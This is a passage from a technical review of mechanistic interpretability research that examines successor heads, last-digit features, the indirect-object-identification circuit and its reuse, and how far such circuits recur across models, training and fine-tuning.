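The swap experiments don't show how the model represents the index itself. To break that representation into separate directions, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on MLP0's output for tokens from ordered sequences, mostly numbers between 0 and 500. The autoencoder had 512 directions, or *features*.

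For each number, the researchers removed one feature at a time from the autoencoder's reconstruction, passed the rest through head 12.0, and noted which removal most reduced the probability of the successor. The most important feature for "13" was usually also the most important for "3", "23" and other numbers ending in 3. On average, the feature that most often ranked first for a given last digit did so for 58.5% of the numbers ending in that digit, while other features ranked first for the rest.

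The researchers then averaged the most common top feature for each last digit over 100 training runs of the autoencoder. They call the ten results the *mod-10 features*, $f_0$ to $f_9$, where "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10. When they passed $f_3$ alone through the head, it raised the logits of numbers ending in 4. The other features behaved the same way.

A sparse autoencoder's features can reflect its own training more than the model, so Gould and colleagues looked for the same structure with two other methods. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier that they trained to read the last digit of a number from MLP0's output. The directions it learned were similar to the mod-10 features (average cosine similarity 0.71). Its training data contained only numbers written in digits, but it also gave the right answer for 94 of 102 tokens of other kinds, including number words,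 months, days and Roman numerals.

Its eight mistakes were "January", "December", "Friday", "Saturday", "Sunday", "V", "X" and "XV". The errors on January and December suggest that counting in tens doesn't suit a sequence of twelve. January and November are months 1 and 11, so they share a last digit, as do February and December, months 2 and 12. Gould and colleagues found that $f_1$ behaves like "November" and $f_2$ like "February", which leaves no feature for January or December.

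The other method looked at single neurons in MLP0. The researchers ablated each neuron in turn while the model processed the numbers 0 to 99 and found the 16 whose removal most harmed successor prediction. Many of these neurons fire periodically as the numbers increase, and the most common period is 10. However, the features don't correspond one to one with neurons. For example, at least two neurons contribute to $f_6$.

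The researchers also trained probes for every divisor from 2 to 25 to see whether 10 is special. Several did well on numbers, but the probe for 10 transferred best to other sequences. On the months, it gave ten correct answers, compared with eight for the probe for 12. On the days, it got four out of seven, and the probe for 7 got none.

### Adding and subtracting digits

If the features really represent the last digit, exchanging one for another should change the number that the head increments. Gould and colleagues tried this by editing the vector for "fifth". With $x$ for MLP0's output, they computed

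$$x' = x - k f_5 + k f_7, \qquad k = \lambda\,(x \cdot f_5)$$

The dot product $x \cdot f_5$ measures how much of feature 5 the vector contains. Each feature has length 1, so with $\lambda = 1$ the subtraction removes exactly the part of the vector that lies along $f_5$. The formula then adds the same amount of $f_7$. If the rest of the vector still represents "an ordinal word", the result should behave like "seventh", and the head should turn it into "eighth". Among the ordinal words, "eighth" did get the highest logit. The edit changed the place without changing the sequence, as the index and sequence hypothesis predicts.

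The method works best when the new digit is larger than the old one. In those cases, it succeeded 89% of the time for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% of the time for the months. The months also needed a stronger edit ($\lambda = 2$).

The edit usually fails when the new digit is smaller. Removing feature 5 from "35" and adding feature 3 should make the vector behave like "33", but Gould and colleagues report that the head gave high logits to "43". They seem to leave out the step where the head adds one, as it did for "fifth". With that step, the numbers should be 34 and 44, but the result is ten too high either way. In the table for the twenties, two-thirds of the edits towards a smaller digit overshot by ten.

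The cause is the head's bias towards later words in a sequence. Given "fifth", it gives "sixth" the highest logit, but it also gives later words like "eighth" higher logits than earlier ones like "second". This bias helps edits towards a larger digit and hinders edits towards a smaller one. For "35", the number 43 fits both the edit and the bias, because it ends in 3 and is larger than 35. Months have no such alternative, and edits that should have moved "March" back to January or February failed.

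The mod-10 features don't have this bias, so if the head's output depended only on them, it would favour smaller and larger numbers equally. The head must therefore also use other information about size. It needs this information to get from "39" to "40" too, because $f_9$ supports every number ending in 0 and doesn't determine the tens digit.

The features could not steer the days or the letters. When the researchers passed the features through the head and looked at the logits for days, they found no clear relation between a feature and the day that should follow. The best account of how the head increments numbers therefore doesn't explain how it turns "Monday" into "Tuesday".

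### Circles, digits and helices

Later research has filled in some of what the mod-10 features leave out. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, point out that Gould's group looked only at the units digit. They trained a separate probe for each digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The probes assume that the model arranges the ten possible values of a digit $d$ around a circle:

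$$\text{circle}_{10}(d) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right)$$

Together, the probes recovered all the digits of a number about 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Attempts to read the whole number at once succeeded less than 1% of the time, and accuracy was 20% or less for most other bases. If Pythia uses a similar code, the ten mod-10 features could be ten points around the circle for the last digit, and the tens digit would have its own circle.

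To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit halfway round its circle, which should add or subtract 5. For example, 375 should become 325. When asked to add zero to the edited number, the model gave the exact intended result in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A random replacement would almost never succeed, so the circles do affect the output. But most edits did not produce the intended number, which suggests that the model also stores numbers in other ways or had already passed some of the information on.

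Patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers are very common in language models. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found them in the number embeddings of GPT-2 XL and other models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found the same dominant frequencies in models from different families.

A periodic pattern alone is weak evidence, however. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found one even in the raw frequencies of numbers in text, with no model involved. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on the same text. Both developed strong periodic patterns in their number embeddings, but a linear probe could read the last digit only from the transformer's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on the transformer and stayed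 at chance on the LSTM. This difference is possible because the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit can have a distinct average position and still be so spread out that they overlap with the others.

Fu and colleagues also retrained the transformer after replacing every number in the text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same. The periodic pattern remained, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. Transformers therefore seem to learn a usable last digit from the contexts in which numbers occur. Gould's probe and the "fifth" to "eighth" experiment are stronger evidence than a periodic pattern because they show that the information can be decoded and that it affects the head's output.

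The greater-than bias may come from another part of the representation. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes numbers in three mid-sized models as lying on a generalised helix, which combines circles with a straight line. A post with the same title explains that the line was added because circles alone can't easily represent size, since a point moving around a circle eventually returns to where it started. The post also reports that the direction of greatest variation in GPT-J is close to linear for the numbers 0 to 99. A head that reads such a direction could favour larger numbers whatever their last digit. That would fit the behaviour of head 12.0, but none of these studies examined the head.

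### Does this explain the days?

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that several models also arrange the seven days and the twelve months in calendar order, each around a circle. There is no reason for a circle of seven to line up with a circle of ten, which may explain why the mod-10 features fail on days. Gould's probe for 7 would not have found a circle of days, because the researchers trained it on numbers. Its failure shows that days don't share a seven-part code with numbers, but not whether days have a code of their own.

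A model can have circles for days and months without using them to calculate. The same paper reports that GPT-2 has the circles but hardly ever answers questions such as "Two days from Monday is" correctly. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions. It also has these circles, but it works out "six months after August" by adding numbers rather than by moving six steps around the circle of months. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and later converts 14 into "February".

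The main evidence comes from moving intermediate results between prompts. The researchers found the part of the residual stream around layer 18 that holds the answer, and copied it from a question about months into a plain addition problem. The model then gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. They also found 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP that compute sums for numbers, months, days and hours. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator*, a less technical account of the same work, describes these neurons as a single "addition module".

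This two-stage method also explains some of the model's errors. Llama correctly answered 92% of the questions about days and 82% of those about months when the step was no longer than one full cycle, and most of its errors were on questions where the answer wraps round to the start. On months questions that the model got wrong, Feucht and colleagues found the correct sum in 63% of their interventions, so the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the result into a month.

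A difference between the two tasks may explain why the features for the last digit fail on days in Pythia, even if Llama treats days as numbers. Llama has to add an arbitrary number of days. An MLP more than halfway through the model does the sum, and later layers convert the result. Head 12.0 always moves one step, and its OV matrix has to get from "Sunday" to "Monday" without an intermediate 8. It could do this with seven separate associations, one from each day to the next.

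Some evidence supports treating the days as separate items. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the vector for a day gradually around the circle in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's later behaviour changed very little near each day and rapidly in between. They also looked for meanings that might lie between two days, such as late evening or uncertainty about which day it is. Times of day moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. When a prompt was uncertain between two days, the vector moved towards the centre of the circle instead of along it.

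In ordinary text, the preceding words shifted the vectors of all seven days in much the same way and largely preserved their arrangement. That would help a head recognise "Monday" in many contexts. Gupta and colleagues also found the stepwise response in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, although part of it comes from the models' predictions of the day names. Their results fit a head that stores a separate successor for each day, but they didn't test such a head.

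Gould and colleagues' search method may also have contributed to the failure. Numbers dominated the autoencoder's training data, and the researchers considered only the features it learned for number tokens, so they could easily have missed a feature specific to days. Days can't be wholly separate from numbers in Pythia, though, since the number probe got four of the seven days right and the index of a Roman numeral could select the right day. The later work makes it plausible that days also have a structure of their own that number features don't capture. To test whether head 12.0 uses that structure, someone would have to edit it in MLP0's output and see whether the head's prediction changes to match.

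### What head 12.0 does in ordinary text

So far, the evidence concerns what the head would write if it attended to a suitable token. To see when it matters in practice, Gould and colleagues took 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text that also served as Pythia's training data. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average and measured the rise in the loss, the penalty that training minimises. They then sorted the cases where the head had helped into four types of behaviour:

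- In *succession*, one of the five tokens the head attends to most has the correct next token as its successor. After "low-dose administration of 14- and", for example, the next token is "15".
- In *acronyms*, the correct next token is an acronym whose last letter is the first letter of the word the head attends to most. After "Microsoft Test Manager (", the next token is "MT".
- In *greater-than* cases, the correct token comes later in the same sequence than a token the head attends to, but isn't its immediate successor.
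- In *copying*, the correct token has already occurred, and it is among the five the head attends to most.

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss, more than any other behaviour. Acronyms, greater-than cases and copying together made up about a third, and the remaining 28.7% fitted none of these four behaviours.

The shares depend on how the researchers measured the head's contribution. They repeated the analysis with resample ablation and with the head's indirect and total effects:

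| Effect measured | Ablation | Succession | Acronyms | Greater-than | Copying | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Resample | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 35% |
| Indirect | Mean | 6.5% | 2.8% | 12% | 9.0% | about 70% |
| Indirect | Resample | 5.8% | 2.7% | 11% | 8% | about 73% |
| Total | Mean | 27% | 8.2% | 10% | 8.4% | about 46% |
| Total | Resample | 30% | 6.5% | 11% | 6.2% | about 46% |

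Succession accounts for a much larger share of the head's direct effect than of its indirect effect. This suggests that later components rarely need to process the successor before it affects the prediction, which supports the idea of a short path from the head to the unembedding. But when the analysis includes indirect effects, nearly half of the head's benefit is unexplained.

Gould and colleagues call the head *interpretably polysemantic*, meaning it has several distinct functions that people can recognise. The strongest evidence is that it handles both succession and acronyms. Greater-than behaviour could be a by-product of succession, since the head's weights already favour later items in a sequence, but no rule for finding the next item would turn "Test" into "MT". The researchers found the combination surprising because the two tasks can arise in the same context. For instance, "the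 First Limited Corporation" might be followed by either "Second" or "FLC", and the same head could support both.

### The numbered-list test

The text samples show that when the head helps, succession is often the reason. Gould and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether the head usually supplies the next item when a text calls for one. They collected 64 prompts from real documents with numbered lists, footnotes or citations, and ablated the direct effect of each head in Pythia-1.4B. In all 64, ablating head 12.0 lowered the logit of the correct token more than ablating any other head.

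Some prompts used letters or Roman numerals, with "(A)" leading to "B" in one and "(i)" leading to "ii" in another. In a list of references, the model had to continue from "[9]" to "10", even though the text just before the new item ended in "16". If the head had incremented the most recent number, it would have supported "17". Something must therefore direct the head's attention to the right item, and the path from MLP0 to the unembedding doesn't include that step.

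The paper's main text says the experiment shows that successor heads are necessary for numbered lists. The appendix describing the experiment claims only "some evidence" that they are mainly responsible for the incrementing, which is closer to what the test can support. Ranking first doesn't show how much a head contributed, or whether the model would have given a wrong answer without it. The researchers measured direct effects, so later components could not compensate as they do for the name movers. The test also doesn't show whether successor heads matter for days or months in ordinary sentences.

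Showing that the head is necessary would require removing it completely, checking how often the model still finds the next item, and comparing the result with the effect of removing other heads, which can also lower accuracy. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports such a comparison in Pythia 1B, a smaller model from the same family. Removing five heads whose attention patterns resembled those of successor heads lowered accuracy on sequences by 38 percentage points. Removing five random heads from the same layers lowered it by 21 points on average, with a standard deviation of 29.5.

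## Do the same heads appear in other tasks and other models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B. These findings matter more if the same heads recur across tasks and models, because research on small models can then help explain large ones. Gould and colleagues present successor heads as evidence for a weak form of *universality*, the idea that different neural networks develop the same internal structure.

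Two models can be alike in at least four ways:

- They can show the *same behaviour*, for example by answering "Mary".
- They can use the *same algorithm*, such as finding the repeated name and then copying the other one.
- They can contain the *same kind of head*, whatever its layer and number.
- They can have the *same internal features*, such as one direction for each last digit.

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another, because two models could follow the same steps with different components, or contain similar heads but use them for different purposes. The same distinctions apply when one model does two tasks.

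### Picking a colour instead of a name

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether the IOI circuit also handles a task that doesn't involve names. In the Colored Objects task, a prompt lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of one of them. A solved example with three other objects comes first, so that the model answers with a colour.

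GPT-2 small does badly on this task, so the researchers used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They first repeated the IOI analysis on the larger model and found all the classes of head that Wang and colleagues had described, but one class behaved differently. The negative name mover in GPT-2 medium (head 19.1) attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model choose "Mary", whereas those in GPT-2 small lower the logit of "Mary". Head 19.1 had a larger effect on the logit difference than any other head.

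For the question about the pencil, path patching revealed three stages:

1. At the second "pencil", duplicate token heads such as 6.4 and induction heads such as 9.3 detect that the word has occurred before.
2. At the end of the prompt, heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 attend to "pencil" and "color" in the question and bring information about them to the last position. The researchers call these *content gatherer heads*.
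3. Mover heads, including 15.14 and 16.15, attend to the three colours and copy the one that gets the most attention.

The heads that detect repetition and those that copy are mostly the same ones that GPT-2 medium uses for IOI, but the model steers the mover heads differently. In IOI, the S-inhibition heads direct the movers' attention away from the repeated name, whereas here the content gatherers direct it towards the correct object. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the rate expected from guessing among three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers made no difference.

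To measure the overlap, the researchers took the most important 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. This gave 32 heads across the two tasks, 25 of which (78%) were important for both. Of the other seven, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover mattered only for IOI, and the three content gatherers only for colours. The percentage depends on the cut-off, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to quantify overlap. They also point out that two circuits don't have to overlap. In GPT-2 small, the circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year has almost nothing in common with the IOI circuit.

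### Switching the inhibition heads on

GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. In IOI, the inhibition heads select between the candidates. On the colour task, these heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours. Head 19.1 mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which usually means that a head is idle.

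Merullo and colleagues therefore set these heads' attention by hand. At the last position, they made each head split its attention equally between the two wrong colours and let the rest of the model run normally.

| Heads whose attention the researchers set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

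The intervention introduced no new mistakes. But the researchers had to know the right answer to identify the wrong colours for the heads, so the 93.7% does not measure what the model could achieve on its own. The result for head 19.1 is also unsurprising, because that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

The researchers didn't change the mover heads directly, but after they changed the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours (by 8.7% on average) and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The connection from inhibition heads to mover heads therefore works for colours as it does for names. Within this model, part of the IOI circuit seems to be a general mechanism for choosing among candidates in a text.

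Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model doesn't use the inhibition heads for colours without help because the information about which object the question concerns arrives too late. The content gatherers are mainly in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so this information may be incomplete when the inhibition heads run.

This much sharing also fits Li and Subramani's finding that ablating a task's own circuit harmed performance on that task only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit did.

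### Copying an argument name in Python code

Researchers found a similar copying role in a much smaller model, a four-layer transformer with no MLPs, trained on English text and Python code. A Python function often contains a *docstring*, a description that lists the function's arguments in the order the code defines them. If the arguments are `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and the docstring has already described `load` and `size`, the next name should be `files`. The model predicted the right name about 75% of the time.

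The model could do this in several ways, such as counting the lines of the docstring. To isolate one method, the researchers added extra names to the definition so that counting no longer gave the right answer. The model then had to find the last name described, `size`, in the definition and take the name after it. It still succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 17% for a random guess.

Heads 3.0 and 3.6, in the last layer, do the copying. They attend to all the names in the definition, but about twice as strongly to the correct one. In the definition, heads 1.4 and 2.0 carry information about `size` forward to the position of `files`, by way of the comma between them. In the docstring, head 1.4 acts as an induction head and brings information about `size` to the last position. The copying heads can then find `files` because both positions contain information about `size`.

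The researchers called heads 3.0 and 3.6 *argument movers* because they resemble name movers. The two models have different sizes and training data, so these can't literally be the same heads, but the resemblance is evidence that this kind of head recurs. Other heads signal what the argument movers should attend to instead of what they should avoid, which is closer to the colour task than to IOI.

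Like the successor head 12.0, head 1.4 has more than one function. It acts as an induction head after the word `param` in the docstring, but after a comma in the definition it attends to the last few tokens.

The eight-head circuit is incomplete. With every other head resample-ablated, the model gave the right name 42% of the time. Adding three more heads raised this to 58%, slightly above the full model's accuracy, so some heads outside the circuit may make the right answer less likely.

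### Successor heads from 31 million to 12 billion parameters

A successor head is reused across tasks if the same OV matrix increments numbers, days and months. Gould and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 small, which found that similar heads promote the next number, month and day. They also cite a 2023 study by Michael Lan and Fazl Barez that used an automated method to examine how the circuits for these tasks overlap.

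Gould and colleagues calculated successor scores for models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families. They found heads scoring above their threshold of one half in models with as few as 31 million parameters and as many as 12 billion.

Not every model has a successor head, and size alone doesn't explain which ones do. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL both have one, but GPT-2 Large, which lies between them in size, doesn't. The researchers describe GPT-2 Large as a random pick from the models without a successor head, so it is probably not the only exception. A model without one may still continue sequences. Several heads might each handle some sequences, or one head might give the right successor for slightly less than half the tokens and so miss the threshold.

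The researchers also tested the heads on Roman numerals, which they had left out of the successor score. Many models did well, including every Pythia model tested (all with at least a billion parameters), but the original Llama-7B did poorly. A high score shows that a head's ability extends beyond the eight sequences the researchers chose. Since the models had seen Roman numerals in training, it doesn't show that the head could continue an entirely new sequence.

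There is less evidence that these heads share the same internal features. The autoencoders that found the last-digit features in Pythia-1.4B found the same pattern, with the same settings, in Pythia-2.8B and in a version of GPT-2 medium trained at Stanford. The paper's conclusion refers to similar features "in all cases", but the autoencoder results cover only three models from two families.

### Three models that continue sequences

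Xu compared models that differ in more than size. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B have the same basic design but were trained on different text. OLMoE was trained on the same text as OLMo but is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer has 64 alternative MLPs and each token uses only eight of them. It has 7 billion parameters in total and uses about 1 billion for each token.

Given five consecutive days, months, ordinal words or numbers, all three models predicted the next item in 76% to 81% of cases. Xu then looked for heads that attend strongly from the last item to itself, as a successor head should when it increments that item. He removed the top five candidates in each model and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing five random heads in the same layers, repeating the random removal ten times.

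| Model | Accuracy | Where the top candidate attends | Loss without the five candidates (points) | Loss without five random heads (points, mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | Head 3.5: 91% to the previous token, 7% to the last item | 38.1 | 21.0 ± 29.5 |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | Head 0.2: 98% to the last item | 80.5 | 57.5 ± 18.1 |
| OLMoE | 76.3% | Head 0.15: 95% to the last item | 1.7 | 21.3 ± 31.7 |

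In Pythia 1B, even the best candidate hardly attends to the item it would have to increment. In OLMo, removing the candidates eliminates the ability, but all five are in layer 0, where removing almost any five heads does severe damage. In OLMoE, the candidates matter less than random heads.

Xu's experiment didn't test for the successor heads of Gould and colleagues, so it doesn't show that they fail to generalise. Gould and colleagues identify successor heads by their OV weights. Xu selected heads by where they attend, and a head can attend to the current token without incrementing it. The OLMo candidates are in layer 0, so they run too early to use the mechanism found in Pythia-1.4B, which starts with the output of the first layer's MLP. To compare the two studies directly, someone would have to calculate successor scores for the heads in these three models and then remove the heads that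 score highest.

Xu's causal tests do measure how much the models depend on other heads, which the weights can't show. Removing a set of previous-token heads reduced accuracy on sequences by 28.0 points in Pythia 1B and by 57.6 in OLMoE. The path that Gould and colleagues describe contains no such heads. It can explain how "Thursday" becomes "Friday" but not how the model detects that the text is a list of days in order. The previous-token heads may help with that, although the experiment doesn't show what information they supply.

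### The name task in the same three models

Xu ran a similar experiment on IOI. All three models preferred the right name to the wrong one in more than 99% of prompts, with average logit differences between 3.6 and 4.0. But removing the same kinds of head had very different effects on how often each model's top prediction was the right name:

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
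| Previous-token heads | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Five name mover candidates | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Five S-inhibition candidates | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Xu concludes that the three models solve the same problem with different mechanisms, and that researchers should search for the circuit again in each new model. The differences in the table are large, but there are reasons to interpret them with caution.

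Other heads may have compensated for the removed name mover candidates in Pythia 1B, as they do in GPT-2 small. Because of this possible self-repair, the small gain doesn't show that those candidates are irrelevant. When Xu removed both the name mover and S-inhibition candidates, accuracy fell by 53 points and the average logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model slightly preferred the wrong name on average. Removing either group alone had a much smaller effect on accuracy.

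Accuracy can also stay the same when removing heads makes the model favor the right name by less. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition candidates left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Measured by logit difference, S-inhibition heads matter in all three models.

Finally, Xu reports that GPT-2 small can't do the task. In his test, it preferred the right name in only 57% of prompts, compared with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues measured on very similar sentences. Several other groups have also found that GPT-2 small is reliable on this task. Xu's set-up must differ from theirs in some way, and that difference could have affected his results for the other models too.

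### When the heads appear in training

Researchers can also test whether these heads are accidents by watching them form during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using the Pythia models, whose developers saved 154 versions of each model over 300 billion tokens of training. For models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the researchers automatically searched each version for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They then scored each head in the circuit on how closely it behaved like each known type.

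| Kind of head | When it appears |
|---|---|
| Induction heads | Soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
| Successor heads | At about the same time as induction heads |
| Name movers | Between 2 and 8 billion tokens |
| Copy suppression heads | In the same period as name movers, but at varying speeds and strengths |

All four therefore develop within about the first 3% of training, regardless of model size. The name movers appear just before the ability to do IOI or at the same time, and Tigges and colleagues infer that the heads are responsible for it. Timing alone couldn't establish that, but they had also used path patching to confirm that heads of these types belong to the circuits.

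Larger models did not always learn IOI faster. The models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters were the quickest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the pace of the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the time the heads take to form may limit how quickly any model can learn the task.

Successor heads also appear to form more gradually than induction heads. Gould and colleagues tracked successor scores through the training of several Pythia and GPT-2 models and saw no sudden change like the one Olsson and colleagues reported for induction heads.

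Tigges and colleagues found that some heads took on a function and later lost it, while the model remained as good at the task as before. For IOI, other heads took over and the overall algorithm stayed the same. The algorithm was also similar in small and large models, although the larger ones used more components. This suggests that the specific head performing a function, such as 9.6, is the least stable part of a circuit. Similarly, Xu reports that in his earlier work, a small model trained six times from different random starting points did not have the same induction heads each time.

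The same kind of head can also have opposite effects on the same task, depending on what earlier components have already predicted. In GPT-2 small, copy suppression heads make the model less likely to choose "Mary". In the Pythia models, they make it more likely to choose "Mary" by lowering the logit of "John", as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium. Tigges and colleagues explain that earlier components in Pythia have already raised the logits of both names, and the heads suppress the name that occurs more often.

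These results are hard to reconcile with Xu's claim that Pythia 1B relies mainly on previous-token heads for IOI, since Tigges and colleagues found name movers in both smaller and larger Pythia models. Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Tigges and colleagues found the components that affect the answer and then asked what they do, while Xu chose heads by their attention patterns and then asked whether they affect the answer.

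### What further training does to the heads

Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a narrower set of texts. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences. The logit difference rose from about 3.6 to 11.6 after three passes through the data and to 26.8 after a hundred.

The model mostly strengthened its old method instead of developing a new one. After a hundred passes, the circuit the researchers found had a logit difference of 26.65 when run on its own, and the heads of the original IOI circuit produced all but 0.41 of that. Name mover 9.9 attended less to the repeated name and wrote the right name more strongly. Head 10.10 changed from a backup to a regular name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

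When Chhabra and colleagues copied the fine-tuned heads' attention patterns into the original model, its performance also improved. Some of the gain must therefore come from where the heads attend, not only from what they output.

The negative name movers also became stronger, which seems odd after so much training on the task, since they work against the right answer. Copy suppression may explain part of the increase, because the name movers were now predicting "Mary" much more strongly.

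The researchers then tried to damage the circuit. They fine-tuned the original model on sentences that ended with a random name that had not appeared before, so that copying was always wrong. After three passes, the model's top five predictions for a sentence about John and Mary were all women's names with very similar logits:

| Predicted name | Logit |
|---|---|
| Mary | 21.70 |
| Elizabeth | 21.40 |
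| Melissa | 21.34 |
| Christine | 21.24 |
| Stephanie | 21.08 |

"Mary" was still ahead, but only about 1.35 times as probable as "Elizabeth". The name movers had lost their ability to copy the right name, and the researchers found no new mechanism that suppressed it. When they retrained the damaged model on correct sentences, the original mechanisms returned after a few passes.

These results come from one small model that already had a working circuit. They show that training tends to reuse existing heads, but not whether two models trained separately will develop the same ones. They also suggest that a circuit found in a finished model can remain a useful guide after further training.

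### Shared directions in six models

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) starts from the idea that heads may be the wrong thing to compare, because many different sets of weights can carry out the same computation. It studies what stays the same when the weights differ.

Its simplest experiment illustrates this with three very small transformers that learned the same task from different random starting points. Their weights had almost nothing in common. In each model, a *core* of three directions was enough to do the task, and these directions were nearly perpendicular from one model to the next. But after a linear map between the models, the values along these directions had correlations of about 0.99, which means the models had stored the same information in different directions.

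To find a core, the study combines two measurements at a given layer. The matrix $H$ contains the model's internal state on each prompt, with the average subtracted. The matrix $J$ contains the sensitivity of the answer to small changes in that state. A singular value decomposition of their product,

$$H J^{T} = U \Sigma V^{T},$$

then ranks directions by how much they vary between prompts and how much they affect the answer. A direction must do both to rank highly. The study keeps the top few and tests them by intervention.

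It applied this method to IOI in six models: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. In each, it found a core at the repeated name (S2), a quarter to halfway through the layers, and another at the last position (END), about three-quarters of the way through or later. That order matches the circuit in GPT-2 small.

The study scores each intervention from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model always favours the right name, 0.5 is chance and 0 means it always favours the wrong one. The sentence patterns and names in the tests were not used to find the cores.

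| Intervention | Score across the six models |
|---|---|
| Keep only the two cores at S2 and END | Above 0.99 |
| Reverse the core at either position | Below 0.07 |
| Remove both cores | 0.53 to 0.69 |

The cores in these tests had 16 to 143 dimensions in total, depending on the model. Smaller cores, with 6 to 51 dimensions, were enough to preserve or reverse the answer, but removing them didn't reliably destroy the ability. The models apparently store some of the information in more than one place.

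By itself, this is modest evidence for a shared algorithm. Any model that solves the task must register which name is repeated and use that information at the end, so one would expect to find it near S2 and END. The study therefore also compared how the two cores are connected. With $z_S$ for the state of the core at S2, $z_E$ for the state at END and bars for averages, it fitted a linear rule in each model:

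$$\hat{z}_E = \bar{z}_E + A\,(z_S - \bar{z}_S)$$

The matrix $A$ predicts how the core at END will change if the core at S2 changes. When used in the model it came from, $A$ explained an average of 77% of the actual change after an intervention. When translated for use in another model, it still explained 60%, but it explained none of the change when the translation was scrambled.

This result supports the claim that different model families represent and use the information in similar ways, if we allow a translation between their internal directions. It provides little evidence about heads, because the method doesn't identify which components read from the cores or write to them. Llama-3.1 could have a close match for the core of GPT-2 small without having an S-inhibition head or a name mover.

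### How far the evidence reaches

Each of the four kinds of similarity has its own evidence, and the evidence extends to models of different sizes.

| Claim | Main evidence | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Models from several families choose the right name in IOI | 32 billion parameters |
| Same algorithm | IOI circuits in Pythia models of different sizes; cores at S2 and END | 2.8 billion for circuits, 32 billion for cores |
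| Same kind of head | Successor scores; name movers in IOI circuits | 12 billion for successor heads, 2.8 billion for name movers |
| Same internal features | Features for the last digit; the translated rule that connects the IOI cores | 2.8 billion for digits, 32 billion for the rule |

The claim that the behaviour recurs is the least disputed but also the least informative, since researchers chose these tasks partly because small models can do them. Tigges and colleagues provide the best evidence that the algorithm recurs, but within a single family of models. Xu's results are evidence against this across families, subject to the reservations about self-repair and GPT-2 small. Successor heads are the strongest case for a recurring kind of head, because the same test of the weights identifies them in three families, although GPT-2 Large shows that they are not universal. The claim that features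 recur has the narrowest support, since it rests on three models for digits and holds only after translation for IOI.

Even the 32-billion-parameter model is from 2024, and the companies behind the most capable models of 2026 generally don't release their weights or parameter counts. Outside researchers therefore can't calculate a successor score or patch a head in those models. They also can't assume that a larger model of a different design works the same way. OLMoE, the only mixture-of-experts model compared here, gave some of the results that fit the earlier circuits least well.

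Current models also go through long periods of reinforcement learning after learning to predict text. The closest evidence on how later training affects name movers is a fine-tuning experiment by Chhabra and colleagues, which used a 124-million-parameter model and one type of sentence.

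## How much of the model's behaviour do the circuits explain?

Researchers test a circuit by running it on its own and comparing it with the whole model. In this test, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit recover 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. But that figure is an average over many prompts, and it depends on how one switches off the other heads. (For successor heads, Gould and colleagues measured something narrower, the share of one head's benefit that fits recognisable behaviours.)

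### Three criteria for a circuit
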